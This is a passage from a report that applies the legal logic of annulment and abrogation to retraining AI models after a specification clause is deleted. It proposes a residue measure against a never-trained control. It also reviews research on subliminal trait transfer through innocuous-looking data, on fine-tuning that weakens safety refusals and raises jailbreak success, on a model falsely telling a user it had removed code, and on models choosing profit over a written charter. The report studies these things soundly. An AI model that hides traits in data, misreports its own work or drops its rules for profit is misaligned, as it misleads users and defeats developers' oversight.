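| d (council house) | holds, by r2 | holds | does not hold |
| e (parking permit) | holds, by r3 and r4 | holds | holds, by r4 |
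| f (works in the town) | holds, as a fact | holds | holds |

Governatori and Rotolo derive the annulment column line by line. They don't spell out the abrogation column, but it follows from conclusion persistence. The table covers only time 10, which matters for e. Rule r3 gave her the permit from time 10 onward, while r4 has a transient conclusion and gives it to her only at time 10. After an annulment, she would presumably lose it from time 11.

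As printed, the construction also seems to go wrong in cases the example doesn't cover. If another rule classed the woman as needy because of a disability, she should remain needy when the income rule is removed. But the defeater in step 2 has no premises, so it would still block b, and ann(b) would then cancel the house. Step 5 protects independent support for d and e but not for b. Fixing this would require ranking the defeater below other rules for b, as Governatori and Rotolo did in their timeless version, and also letting those rules defeat ann(b).

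The opposite mistake can happen when a rule has two premises in the dependence set. Suppose needy people with a permit park for free, so that b and e together yield g. Step 3 copies this rule as "ann(b) and ann(e) ⇒ ann(g)". ann(e) doesn't follow, so ann(g) doesn't either, and free parking carries over from repository 1 although she is no longer needy. Copying the rule separately for each such premise would probably solve this, because a conclusion loses its support when any one of its premises is annulled.

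### Norms that expire

In *Logics for Legal Dynamics*, Governatori and Rotolo (2015) later rebuilt the logic in steps from basic defeasible logic. They used it for derogations and changes to a norm's text as well as for the two kinds of removal. In all these versions, a rule is in force either for one moment or indefinitely. Many real norms have an expiry date, and Cristani and colleagues replace the two labels with a duration, so a rule can start at a given time and last six months, for example.

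Italian governments can issue urgent decrees that last at most sixty days unless parliament converts them into ordinary law. Cristani and colleagues imagine one that suspends interest on the previous year's fines. People apply online, and if they hear nothing for thirty days, the application succeeds. Before the sixty days end, the Constitutional Court annuls the decree. People still waiting get nothing, and people whose thirty days have already passed lose the benefit they had obtained.

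Legislatures can also change a norm's expiry date. They can bring it forward, as when parliament replaces a decree early, or push it back, as Italian regions often do when a call for projects attracts too few good applications. Cristani and colleagues define two operations for each direction, which differ in what happens to the norm's effects in the period that the change adds or removes. The names can be confusing. A "forward annulment", for example, ends a norm early but keeps its past effects, which lawyers would ordinarily call an abrogation.

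Cristani and colleagues give the example of a law that lets people fish in ponds without a licence from January to June 2016, provided they obtain one by the end of June. On 31 May the government extends the permission through July but keeps the deadline for applications. The formal version extends the whole rule by a month, makes a second copy for July alone, and then cancels that copy. Since the law is a single rule in the example, it isn't clear how these steps separate the permission to fish from the deadline. The paper also leaves the interaction between temporary norms and the full sequence of repositories to future work.

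### Whether a change is itself lawful

Governatori and Rotolo define annulment and abrogation on the assumption that somebody had the power to make the change. In *When Do Rule Changes Count-as Legal Rule Changes?*, King, Dignum and Jonker examine that power. Their framework also has two timelines, one of versions and one of states inside each version. It represents legislative power with "counts-as" rules, under which, for example, a majority vote in parliament counts as a change to a rule. These rules can themselves change, and whether a vote counts can depend on what the new law would do. King and colleagues object that earlier defeasible logics of rule change leave out this mutual dependence.

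They illustrate it with a parliament that votes to remove, from the very beginning, the rule that allows it to remove rules. If the vote took effect, the parliament would never have had the power to hold the vote. In their framework, the change does not happen, and the parliament keeps its power.

In another case, a monarch decrees that all fences must be painted white, and parliament then retroactively removes the monarch's power to make law, which also invalidates the decree. The dependence set alone would not show this, because it contains statements such as "she is needy" but not rules made under an annulled power.

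A longer example is based on British tax law for residents in foreign business partnerships. It assumes that a government may not create new tax debts for the past. This assumption stands in for the ban on retroactive criminal law in the European Convention on Human Rights. The government votes to withdraw the current tax rule and restore an older, stricter one, both with effect from the start. Only the withdrawal is valid, because the restoration would create past debts, so the country is left without any tax rule on the matter. A real court might well treat the two votes as inseparable. *Governing Governance* (King 2016) includes this analysis in a larger framework for legal systems in which higher bodies limit what lower ones can enact.

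### Two dates in a legal database

People who build legal databases have arrived at a similar pair of timelines. de Martim (2026), in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, criticizes AI systems that answer legal questions by searching for passages similar to the question. Brazil's constitution, for instance, has listed housing as a social right only since an amendment in 2000. If someone asks whether the right existed in 1999, a system that finds the current text will wrongly suggest that it did. Successive versions of the article share most of their words, so a search by similarity can't reliably pick out the one that applied in a given year.

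de Martim argues that a legal database should record two dates separately, as database researchers do with other kinds of records. *Valid time* is when a norm has legal effect, and *transaction time* is when it entered the official record. They come apart when a law is retroactive, when it starts later than its publication, or when somebody corrects the official record. Valid time corresponds roughly to the timeline inside a repository, and transaction time to the sequence of repositories.

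Court decisions can change a norm without changing its text. Brazil's constitutional presumption of innocence has had the same wording since 1988. In 1991 the courts allowed prison sentences to begin after a conviction on appeal. They reversed this in 2009, returned to it in 2016 and reversed it again in 2019. De Martim proposes recording each binding decision as a dated event that changes how the norm operates. In the two-timeline logic, each decision would presumably give the same rule new content in a new repository.

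de Martim limits the proposal to which norms apply and in what state, and leaves out what follows from them in a particular case. Such a database could establish that the income rule was in force in 2006 and that parliament removed it in 2007. To decide whether the woman keeps her council house, one would also need a record of which conclusions rested on the rule and whether they carry over.

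## What would count as annulment or abrogation in a retrained model

Suppose a developer deletes a clause from its specification and retrains its model, but some of the old behaviour remains. No published work appears to apply the logic of annulment and abrogation to trained models, so what follows is an inference from the legal definitions, and other ways of applying them may be possible.

The main difficulty is deciding what in a model corresponds to the norm. It could be the clause in the specification or the *disposition*, meaning the model's tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain kind of input, such as refusing when asked about the dose of a medicine. The choice matters because the same refusal can look like an acceptable leftover of an abrogated norm or like evidence that the removal didn't work.

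### The clause as the norm

If the clause is the norm, it corresponds to the 5,000-euro rule. Training applies the clause, and the disposition is an effect of the clause, just as the woman's status as needy was an effect of the 5,000-euro rule.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) similarly likens writing the principles to legislation, judging which responses comply with them to adjudication, and updating the weights to enforcement. *Can an AI Constitution Grow?* (Lo and Iu) also describes training on written principles as converting them into "behavioral dispositions", among other things.

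If the developer deletes the clause but the disposition survives retraining, this fits the definition of abrogation. Annulment would also remove the disposition. Sometimes a developer will want the disposition to remain. For example, OpenAI presumably still wants its models to show their work on hard calculations, whether or not the Model Spec contains that advice.

A disposition keeps producing new answers. This makes it more like the woman's status as needy, which would also have brought her medical aid later, than like the council house, which she got once. A refusal that the model gives next year because of a deleted clause is like that medical aid. So the kind of abrogation that let her keep the house but ended her status would leave the model's old refusals in place and end the disposition.

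### The disposition as the norm

A disposition has the structure of a norm because it attaches a consequence, such as refusing, to a condition, such as a question about a dose. If the disposition is the norm, each refusal is one of its effects. To abrogate it, the developer has to stop new refusals but can leave past ones alone. To annul it, the developer would also have to undo past refusals as far as possible, perhaps by telling the people who received them that they can ask again.

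If the retrained model still refuses because of its old training, it is applying a rule that should be void, and a void rule yields no new conclusions. This is a *failed repeal*, not annulment or abrogation. It is as if the housing office kept using the 5,000-euro limit in 2008 because nobody had replaced the form. Its decisions would be new ones without a legal basis, so a lawyer wouldn't call them surviving effects of the old rule.

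*Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) gives an example from one conversation. A user asked for a Python function with several helper functions, then cancelled one of them. The model wrote the cancelled helper anyway, added a comment conceding that it wasn't needed, and told the user that it had removed the helper.

The more useful reading depends on what the developer wanted to change. A developer who is tidying up a document may not mind that the model behaves as before, but one who withdraws a refusal rule because it annoyed users or kept them from useful information will see the surviving refusals as a failure.

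### Validity and efficacy

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen distinguished a norm's *validity* (its existence or binding force) from its *efficacy* (whether people follow it and officials apply it). His example in *General Theory of Law and State* (1945) is a rule that judges must punish thieves. If a thief escapes, the rule has no efficacy in that case but is still valid.

A norm can also be valid before it has any efficacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pure Theory of Law* gives the example of a law so new that nobody has had a chance to comply with it. A clause that OpenAI has just added to the Model Spec is in much the same position until a model is trained to follow it.

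In a failed repeal, which is the reverse case, the clause loses its validity when the developer deletes it but keeps its efficacy, because the model still acts on it. Kelsen points out that "the individual ought to do A" and "the individual does not do A" are compatible statements, since one is about a norm and the other about a fact. In the same way, a specification without the refusal clause and a model that still refuses don't contradict each other.

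Kelsen's theory also counts against treating the disposition as a norm. He holds that a norm's validity can come only from another norm, never from a fact, and a disposition is a fact about a set of weights. It resembles a norm, but nothing makes it binding. One can accept this and still speak of a failed repeal, if that means the developer ended the clause's validity but not its efficacy.

Kelsen held that a norm is valid only if it belongs to a legal order that is efficacious as a whole, meaning that people generally follow it. Burazin, in *Efficacy as a Condition of Validity*, reports a stricter version from Kelsen's *General Theory of Norms*, in which each norm must itself be efficacious or at least capable of being so. Under either version, a specification that no training run conveyed to a model would be closer to a draft than to a law in force.

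A developer could try to teach a model directly what makes a rule valid. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a paper about models trained to have a particular character, includes an experimental constitution for ChatGPT whose rules bind because the constitution assigns them, and change only if it changes. A model that fully absorbed this idea might drop a rule on learning that a new version omits it. But a model can learn to refuse without learning why, and such a model may keep refusing even after it learns that the clause is gone.

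### A test for annulment

After an annulment, the current version of the law is what it would be if the norm had never existed. For a retrained model, the equivalent point of comparison is a *never-trained control*, a model that the developer trains in the same way but without ever using the withdrawn clause. If the retrained model behaves like the control on every kind of input, apart from chance variation, the developer has annulled the clause in the model. This standard applies to behaviour, whereas exact unlearning aims to produce the same model that training without the removed data would have produced.

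*It's Just a Small Weapon* has a control of roughly this kind, which uses a constitution of bare rules with only the section on avoiding harm removed. If the new specification also adds or rewords clauses, the control has to be trained on those changes too. Otherwise the comparison would mix the effect of withdrawing one clause with the effects of the other changes.

Take an invented example. A withdrawn clause had required the model to refuse questions about medicine doses. On a fixed set of such questions, the old model refused 92% of the time. The retrained model refuses 20% and the control refuses 8%. The *residue* is the part of the old disposition that remains after retraining and that the control doesn't show:

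`residue = (retrained rate − control rate) / (old rate − control rate)`

In this example, the residue is (20 − 8) / (92 − 8) = 12/84, or about 14%. A residue of 0% means the retrained model refuses as often as the control, and a residue of 100% means retraining did not change the refusal rate.

The control's 8% isn't residue because those refusals have an independent basis, like the parking permit the woman kept because she worked in the town. Some questions about doses suggest the person is planning an overdose, and the model may refuse them under a separate clause on self-harm. Without a control, dividing 20 by 92 would suggest that 22% of the old disposition survives, but that figure includes refusals that never depended on the withdrawn clause.

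What a given residue means depends on which reading one uses:

| Result | If the clause is the norm | If the disposition is the norm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No residue | The developer has annulled the clause, as far as the model goes | The repeal worked. It is an abrogation if past answers stand and an annulment if the developer also undoes them |
| Some residue | The developer has abrogated the clause, and part of its effect stands | The repeal failed, at least in part |

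A residue of 0 is necessary for annulment but not sufficient. The control might refuse 8 questions in 100, all about overdoses, while the retrained model refuses 8 different ones, all about children's medicines. It is therefore better to compare the two models question by question than to compare only their refusal rates. The clause may also have had indirect effects that questions about doses would miss, such as making the model evasive about health in general.

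The residue can also be negative. If the retrained model refused only 4% of the questions, the residue would be about −5%. Retraining would then have removed refusals made on other grounds, much as a careless annulment might cancel the woman's parking permit.

Chance also affects the result. If each model answered a separate sample of 500 questions, the 14% in the example would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 19%. This interval accounts for the choice of questions but not for the randomness of training, so a careful developer would train several controls. The measure is also unreliable for a clause that had little effect on the old model. If the old model had refused 12% of the questions and the control 8%, an error of two percentage points in the retrained model's rate would move the residue by 50 percentage points.

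Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, use a very similar measure. They simulate robots that several users correct in turn, then try to remove one user's influence. Since the users are computer programs, Pathak and Krishna can rerun the whole history without that user to get a control robot that the user never corrected. Their "share of influence left" is the distance between the robot after removal and the control, divided by the distance between the robot before removal and the control. Distance is the average difference between two robots' actions in the same situations.

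Distances can't be negative, and two runs of the same training produce slightly different robots, so even a perfect method would score above zero. Pathak and Krishna therefore estimate how much of the score comes from this noise and subtract it. The correction matters a lot in their experiments because the original robot's distance from the control was only 1.0 to 1.75 times what noise alone would produce.

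### Three ways to retrain

How much residue we should expect depends on where the new training starts and who wrote its data. If the developer continues from the old weights, the old disposition carries over unless the new examples change it, as a statute stays in the legal system until somebody removes it. If the developer merely stops training the model to refuse, without adding examples of good answers about doses, little in the new data may discourage refusing.

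Pathak and Krishna tested this option with a harmful user, H, who had taught a simulated robot two habits. One was putting an object down outside the target area, which every remaining user corrected. In the simpler of the two tasks, the habit's frequency returned to the control's level within eight rounds. In the other, which used a robot arm, it fell to 7% of attempts after two rounds, below the control's 15%, so the residue was negative.

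The other habit was passing through a particular gap in a wall. When all the remaining users preferred a different gap, the robot's use of H's gap fell from 66 percentage points above the control to 18 after two rounds and 10 after eight, a residue of 15%. The habit persisted because each round of training reused some of H's old corrections. When Pathak and Krishna deleted those corrections and changed nothing else, only 1 point remained after eight rounds. A language-model developer who mixes old examples into new training could have the same problem, although these robots used very small networks.

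Another option is to return to the base model, which has had only pretraining, and train it only on data written for the new specification. The disposition then can't carry over through the old weights or data. This is close to how one would build the control, so the residue should be about zero, and the result should count as annulment.

For legislation, Governatori and Rotolo rejected a similar return to the starting point because it would have overwritten a version of the past that courts might still need. A developer can avoid this loss by storing the old weights separately.

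This option can still go wrong. If the pretraining text includes conversations with the old model, the base model may already have learned some of the old behaviour. The order of training can also matter. In one removal method, Pathak and Krishna deleted a user's corrections and retrained on everybody else's in a single mixed pass. The resulting robot was 1.3 times as far from the control as noise would explain. The gap was the same when every user had corrected the original, untaught robot, so that nobody's corrections could reflect anyone else's influence. Replaying the remaining sessions in their original order brought the robot as close to the control as noise allowed. So a change in the training procedure can produce a difference from the control even when nothing of the removed rule is left.

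The remaining option is to retrain the base model on data that the old model wrote. The old weights are gone, but they can still influence the new model through that data. This is realistic because Anthropic has Claude write and rank material that can be used to train later versions.

Pathak and Krishna's robot experiments roughly illustrate the problem. Some users took over control completely, while others only nudged the robot. With a 30% nudge, the recorded correction is 30% what the user wanted and 70% what the robot was already doing, including anything it had learned from the removed user. In the simpler task, even replaying the remaining sessions in order left a share of influence 0.23 above the minimum set by noise. For nudges up to 60%, deleting the user's corrections and retraining in one pass removed no more influence than doing nothing.

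They also tried rebuilding the corrections using each user's true preferences, which a real operator wouldn't know. For nudges up to 30%, this cut the error in how far the robot followed the removed user's preferences by between 43% and 64%. But it hardly brought the robot's actions closer to the control's, because the removed user had also affected which situations the others saw and corrected.

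For a language model, this suggests that deleting every old refusal about medicine doses might not be enough. The old model may have written overcautious answers to other medical questions, or avoided scenarios about medicines altogether. If it also ranks the new model's responses, it may favour refusals. Rewriting each response using the new specification would probably help, given how much the final rewrite mattered in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, but it wouldn't add the scenarios that the old model never wrote.

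### Objections to the comparison

One objection is that a model's dispositions persist for a physical reason, not because of any legal rule. They carry over because training didn't sufficiently change the weights that produce them, whereas the woman's status carries over in the logic because the rule behind it is void and not empty.

This is true, so the logic can't predict how much of a disposition will survive, but it can still supply a standard for judging the result. For Governatori and Rotolo, a retroactive change doesn't alter the past either; people just reason as if the law had changed earlier. The control does something similar for a model, and the comparison works no matter what physically causes the residue.

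The objection does show that behavior from an old rule can survive retraining without being permitted. If the law lets the woman keep her house, she has a right to it, but a residue of 14% only means that some refusals remain, and somebody still has to decide whether they should.

Weights also lack the records that legal annulment requires. Governatori and Rotolo can trace what might depend on an annulled rule through the other written rules, but nobody can do this with weights.

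The control avoids part of this problem because training without the clause also leaves out its indirect effects, even those nobody has identified. But someone still has to think to test for those effects. The developer also needs a control for each clause whose removal it wants to check, and this could be very expensive for a large model. Saving a copy of the weights just before the model first trains on a clause, and starting the control from that copy, would reduce the cost.

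Better records of training might help less than one would expect. Pathak and Krishna logged every correction and everything needed to repeat each update, then used the log to rank six users by their influence on a behaviour. When the users took over control, replaying the log without each user gave a ranking that had a correlation of 0.25 with the true one. Counting each user's relevant corrections did about as well, at 0.24. Noise in the true ranking may partly explain these low correlations. When one of three users was clearly harmful, the replay method identified that user in 85% to 95% of runs. By analogy, a developer might be able to trace a drastic change to one clause but not determine how much each of dozens of clauses contributed to a model's general caution.

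The third objection is about intention. A legislature can choose which effects of a repealed law to save, while a developer may delete a clause without thinking about its existing effects. It would be odd to say this developer "saved" 14% of the refusals.

When a legislature doesn't choose what survives, its savings provisions settle the question, whereas a developer's default is whatever its training process happens to leave behind. The objection therefore seems right about the word "abrogation". The word fits best when the developer decided beforehand which old behaviour could stay, as OpenAI could do for showing work. If nobody decided, it is more accurate to report the remaining behaviour without the legal label.

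### What writers on AI constitutions say about revision

A growing literature discusses how AI constitutions should change, but it is mostly about the document and the models that developers will later train on it. Luxi He and colleagues propose revising ambiguous rules until different interpreters agree on how to apply them. They tested this on 5,000 scenarios drawn from real conversations, and agreement improved. They also suggest borrowing doctrines that let courts strike down laws that are absurd or too vague. These revisions come before the weight update, so they affect what the next round of training teaches.

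Lo and Iu base their model of revision on the "living tree" doctrine of constitutional law, under which a constitution can grow within its basic structure. They would keep a few commitments, such as dignity and equality, stable and let their application to new technologies and cultures change. Developers, regulators, ethicists and affected communities would act as "gardeners" with defined roles. Lo and Iu ask who may amend a principle, by what process and against what standard. These are questions about validity in Kelsen's sense, and a legitimate amendment could still leave a large residue.

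McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, expect governments to try to regulate AI constitutions, partly because a legislator's staff can mark up plain English and partly because any edit affects everything that "a future model learns and does". The second reason is probably overstated if the future model starts from old weights or learns from data that an old model generated. It also leaves out the models already in use. If a law required a company to delete a clause, the company could delete it within a day, but its deployed model would behave exactly as before.

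*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) studies what happens when an AI system holds on to outdated values. It simulates personal assistants that each model their user's values and also influence them. At every step, the assistant's model moves a fixed fraction of the way toward the user's current values. If that fraction is 10% and the user's values change once and then stay the same, about 35% of the original gap remains after ten steps. Assistants that adapt too slowly can hold users to values that no longer suit the users' circumstances. This is a reason to care about old dispositions, but the simulation assumes a rate of updating, so it can't show how quickly retraining would remove a clause from a real model.

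*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges the gap most directly. It argues that revision is part of what makes a constitution legitimate over time, and that changes should be transparent. When a disagreement persists, the document would record the minority's wording beside the majority's, so that a later revision could adopt it. The paper tests how well this process keeps harmful provisions out of the text by simulating 1,000 citizens and a 50-seat committee. It assumes that developers can align a model to whatever document results, and leaves repeated training on successive versions to future work.

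## Experiments that train new behaviour over old

In the experiments closest to such repeated training, researchers teach a model one behaviour and then train it on examples of another. None of the experiments below revises a specification, so they bear on the question only by analogy. But some include a control model that never had the first training, so a comparison can estimate how much of that training's effect remains.

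### Falling back toward pretraining

Training a fine-tuned model further may bring back its pretraining behaviour. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) were early to argue that this is a general tendency of language models, which they called *elasticity*.

Their argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text. If a model gives the next token a probability of 1/2, an efficient code needs one bit to record that token, or three bits if the probability is 1/8. So a model that predicts a text better also compresses it better. A model of limited size can't compress everything well, so when it has to compress several datasets together, it does best overall by favouring the largest, and pretraining data is far larger than fine-tuning data.

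Ji and colleagues consider a developer who trains a fine-tuned model on a small third dataset. Under their assumptions, if the pretraining data is k times as large as the fine-tuning data, the model's fit to the fine-tuning data worsens about k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. They compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end, where the smaller dataset is the weaker spring and stretches more under the same pull.

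Ji and colleagues say the proof's main limitation is that it assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data. The proof also treats all training as one joint compression, so it ignores the order of the datasets. This makes it a doubtful guide to retraining, much as a set of rules without dates was a poor guide to which ones had been abrogated.

In one experiment, they also fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets, saving a copy after every third of the data. They then trained earlier copies on the responses of later ones, and later copies on the responses of earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier copies' responses gave a lower training loss, meaning a better fit, in all 27 comparisons, although the smallest difference was 0.1719 against 0.1721. The earlier copies' responses may simply have been easier to predict.

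In the other experiment, Ji and colleagues trained two models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers and then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but their safety fell faster before levelling off. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. They interpreted this as a return to pretraining behaviour. But the second dataset taught unsafe answers directly, so the models' safety might have fallen and levelled off just because they learned those answers.

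Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, avoided this problem by using harmless data. From 15,000 ordinary examples of instructions and answers, they chose 3,000 in three ways: at random, by how strongly they would change the model's weights, or by whether they would change the weights a moderate amount. Before this training, attacks meant to elicit harmful answers from Qwen 2.5 7B succeeded 2.1% of the time. Afterwards, they succeeded 12.7% of the time with the random examples, 18.4% with the strongest and 5.8% with the moderate ones. The order was the same for Llama 3.1 8B.

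The examples that pushed hardest also moved both models' outputs closer to those of the pretrained model, but only part of the way. By the same measure of distance, the Llama model was still much closer to its aligned version (0.14) than to its pretrained one (0.51). Bach and colleagues are cautious about the mechanism, since these examples pushed the weights only slightly more towards the pretrained model, and only in the last layer.

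Many of the harmful examples were tasks with very short answers, such as choosing a category, where the aligned model would have written much more. So a mismatch in answer length can apparently weaken refusals. Retraining a model on a revised specification could therefore weaken its adherence to clauses the developer meant to keep, even if the new examples have nothing to do with those clauses.

A different theory predicts that old behaviour becomes more durable with more training. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a learner that counts how often its environment has rewarded following a rule and how often it has rewarded finishing a task regardless of the rule. Suppose the learner has seen the rule rewarded 80 times out of 100 and follows it 80% of the time. If the environment now rewards only the task, the two counts become equal after 60 more rewards. If the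 learner had started with 800 out of 1,000, it would take 600.

Violations increase well before that point. After 20 task-only rewards, the first learner follows the rule in 80 of 120 cases, or 67%. The protection is also weaker for a learner with a limited memory. Brennan and colleagues tested small neural networks and don't claim that language models learn in this way. A model that trains on one dataset after another may resemble the learner with a limited memory more than the one that counts everything equally. This would help explain why more safe training did not protect the models of Ji and colleagues.

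### Passing traits on through data

A developer can discard the old weights and still train the new model on data the old model generated. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a trait this way even when the data seems unrelated to the trait. They called this *subliminal learning*.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues. They told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on those numbers. The data contained no mention of cats, but the student sometimes became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also showed it in an open model, Qwen 2.5 7B.

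Their explanation depends on the teacher and student having the same starting weights. If they do, then under suitable conditions, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in roughly the direction the teacher's had moved. They didn't find transfer between models that started from different random weights.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this condition with much smaller models. They compared each student with controls trained on numbers from a model without the preference. When teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, the student had a stronger preference for the animal than every control in 97% of runs. In those runs, the median gain in the probability of naming the animal was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and saw their pretraining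 data in a different order, the student had a stronger preference than every control in 19% of runs, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Some transfer occurred even between models of different designs, so a shared starting point isn't necessary, but it makes transfer much stronger.

Part of the signal was in how often each number appeared. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. This kept between 40% and 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo, another family of models. A filter that looks for suspicious sequences would have nothing to find in such data, because each sequence is random.

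Students were also trained on text they wrote themselves, with the teacher supplying its probabilities for each next token. The preference passed to the students this way too, in fewer training steps. This is a little like having an old model grade a new one's responses, although a grade carries much less information than a full set of probabilities.

Researchers still dispute the conditions under which subliminal learning occurs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training small additions to the weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. But Tang and colleagues also got transfer when they trained all the weights of a Pythia model, so LoRA isn't necessary in that case. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that students often become more likely to show related traits as well as the teacher's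 own.

These results suggest that retraining a base model on data from its predecessor is risky, especially if the predecessor came from the same base, because transfer is strongest between models that share one. But Tang and colleagues mostly studied animal preferences in models with 160 million weights, so it is unclear whether a withdrawn refusal rule would transfer in the same way.

In reinforcement learning, a model's own behaviour can also help preserve its earlier values, because training can strengthen only the responses that the model writes.

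### Training profit over a charter

The most informative experiment for this report has a written rule, a competing motive and a control. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented harbour where an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to crews. Under the harbour's charter, a crew qualifies if it has enough skill, has done fewer than three voyages that week and holds any specialty the voyage requires. The voyage goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest voyages that year, with further rules for ties. The charter never mentions cost. The competing motive is profit, which means choosing the cheapest crew.

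The main experiment used GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, and had three stages:

1. Midtraining on 190 million tokens. One version read documents about clerks who follow the charter, another read about clerks who maximize profit, and a control read unrelated text.
2. General training in following instructions, which was the same for all three.
3. Fine-tuning on 8,192 examples of assignments. In the ambiguous examples, the charter's crew was also the cheapest, so the right answer fitted both motives. In some runs, 164 of the examples (2%) instead showed a case where the motives disagreed and the clerk followed one of them.

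Baines and colleagues then tested each model on 3,000 assignments in which the charter and profit required different crews. The table gives the percentage of charter choices, followed by the percentage of profit choices. In the remaining cases, the model chose another crew or gave an unreadable answer.

| Midtraining | Ambiguous examples only | With 2% profit examples | With 2% charter examples |
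| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charter documents | 90 / 7 | 13 / 82 | 92 / 5 |
| Unrelated text (control) | 37 / 55 | 5 / 92 | 77 / 9 |
| Profit documents | 5 / 92 | 0 / 62 | 38 / 46 |

The charter model followed the charter 90% of the time after fine-tuning with ambiguous examples, but only 13% of the time after fine-tuning with 2% profit examples. The control followed it 5% of the time after the same fine-tuning with 2% profit examples, so the residue is (13 − 5) / (90 − 5), or about 9%.

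For the profit model, 2% charter examples reduced profit choices from 92% to 46%. The control's rate was 9%, which gives a residue of (46 − 9) / (92 − 9), or about 45%. Baines and colleagues write that this model switched to following the charter, but in their results table it still chose profit slightly more often than it followed the charter (46% to 38%).

Conflicting examples made profit choices rarer than ambiguous ones did in both the profit model and the control, but the gap between the two models stayed the same. The profit documents raised profit choices from the control's 55% to 92% with ambiguous examples, and from 9% to 46% with conflicting ones, a gain of 37 percentage points in each case. The charter documents, by contrast, added 53 points with ambiguous examples and only 8 with conflicting ones.

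Both residues are approximate. The measure is defined for a single model before and after retraining, but Baines and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the same midtrained model in different ways. They also trained only one model for each cell of the table, so another run could have given a different result.

The 164 conflicting examples outweighed 190 million tokens of midtraining text. Baines and colleagues variously give the size of the conflicting data as 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000 tokens. At 300 to 1,200 tokens per example, the total would be between about 49,000 and 197,000. Even the largest of these figures is only about a thousandth of the midtraining text.

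But only those 164 examples distinguished the two motives, since the other 8,028 fitted both equally well. The conflicting examples also showed the exact task that the test measured, while many of the documents only described it. In a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, charter documents raised the rate of charter choices from 22% to 65% after ambiguous fine-tuning. When Baines and colleagues used general descriptions in place of all the documents that worked through a case, the rate rose only to 37%.

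Elasticity explains at most part of this. The control preferred profit after ambiguous fine-tuning, so earlier training may have favoured profit, and the charter model may have been reverting toward that preference. But 2% charter examples moved the control just as sharply the other way, to 77% charter choices.

### More documents, same examples

Baines and colleagues also varied the amount of midtraining. They present the results as heatmaps, with the midtraining dose along one side and the mix of fine-tuning examples along the other, and conclude that the mix matters more. Holding the mix fixed shows where the dose matters. These are the percentages of charter choices for Gemma 3 27B:

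| Midtraining tokens | Ambiguous: charter model | Ambiguous: control | 2% profit: charter model | 2% profit: control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 million | 48 | 40 | 5 | 4 |
| 19 million | 46 | 32 | 6 | 5 |
| 50 million | 62 | 26 | 8 | 6 |
| 190 million | 75 | 43 | 5 | 10 |

With ambiguous examples, models trained on more charter documents generally made more charter choices. With 2% profit examples, the dose of charter documents made almost no difference. At the largest dose, the charter model followed the charter less often than the control, a residue of about −8%. The control's documents never concerned the task, yet its rate of charter choices with ambiguous examples ranged from 26% to 43%, so differences of a few points mean little. In GLM-4.5-Air, raising the dose from 190 million to 1 billion tokens increased charter choices with conflicting examples only from 13% to 17%.

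The charter may be an unusually fragile case. Baines and colleagues also repeated an experiment by Chloe Li and colleagues on *Model Spec midtraining*, in which a model trains on documents about a specification and then on examples of following it. They replaced some of the examples with responses that violated the specification and measured misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 1. With none replaced, Qwen 2.5 32B scored 0.06 if it had trained on the documents and 0.44 if it hadn't. With 2% replaced, the scores were 0.31 and 0.65. Both models misbehaved much more, but the benefit of the documents only shrank from 0.38 to 0.34. With 20% replaced, the model trained on the documents scored 0.67, about the same as before any of this training.

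So a small amount of conflicting data can change behaviour a lot without removing the effect of the earlier documents. Someone who looked only at the retrained model's score, without a control, would probably overestimate how much of the old training had gone.

### Rules that no example demonstrates

A developer who deletes a clause might not write any examples that contradict it. Baines and colleagues come closer to this situation in their second setting, a fictional programming language called Python 4. Its rules include ending every line with two semicolons and writing the word "AND" in capitals. The researchers trained models first on documents about eight such rules and then on example programs that used only four of them.

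Use of the other four rules declined anyway. In GLM-4.5-Air it fell from 75% before fine-tuning to 50% after 1,024 examples, and in Gemma 4 31B from 60% to 24%. The controls, which had never read about the language, didn't use these rules at all after the same fine-tuning. Comparing each model before and after the new training gives a residue of about 66% for GLM-4.5-Air and 41% for Gemma 4 31B.

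The decline was uneven. In GLM-4.5-Air, use of the capitals rule fell from 65% to 22%, while use of a rule about writing large numbers rose slightly. The examples also weren't entirely neutral, since each showed a problem solvable without the four missing rules. Still, old behaviour can apparently fade when training just stops demonstrating it, but a developer can't assume all of it will.

The harbour experiment has a similar result for rules that the developer wants to keep. The fine-tuning examples depended on only five of the seven clauses for choosing a crew. When every example followed the charter, the control learned those five clauses as well as the charter model did, without any documents about them. On the other two clauses, the GLM-4.5-Air charter model chose correctly 53% of the time and the control 19%. The documents' effect was visible only in cases the examples didn't cover,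 so a test for residue needs to include such cases.

### What stays in conversation and reasoning

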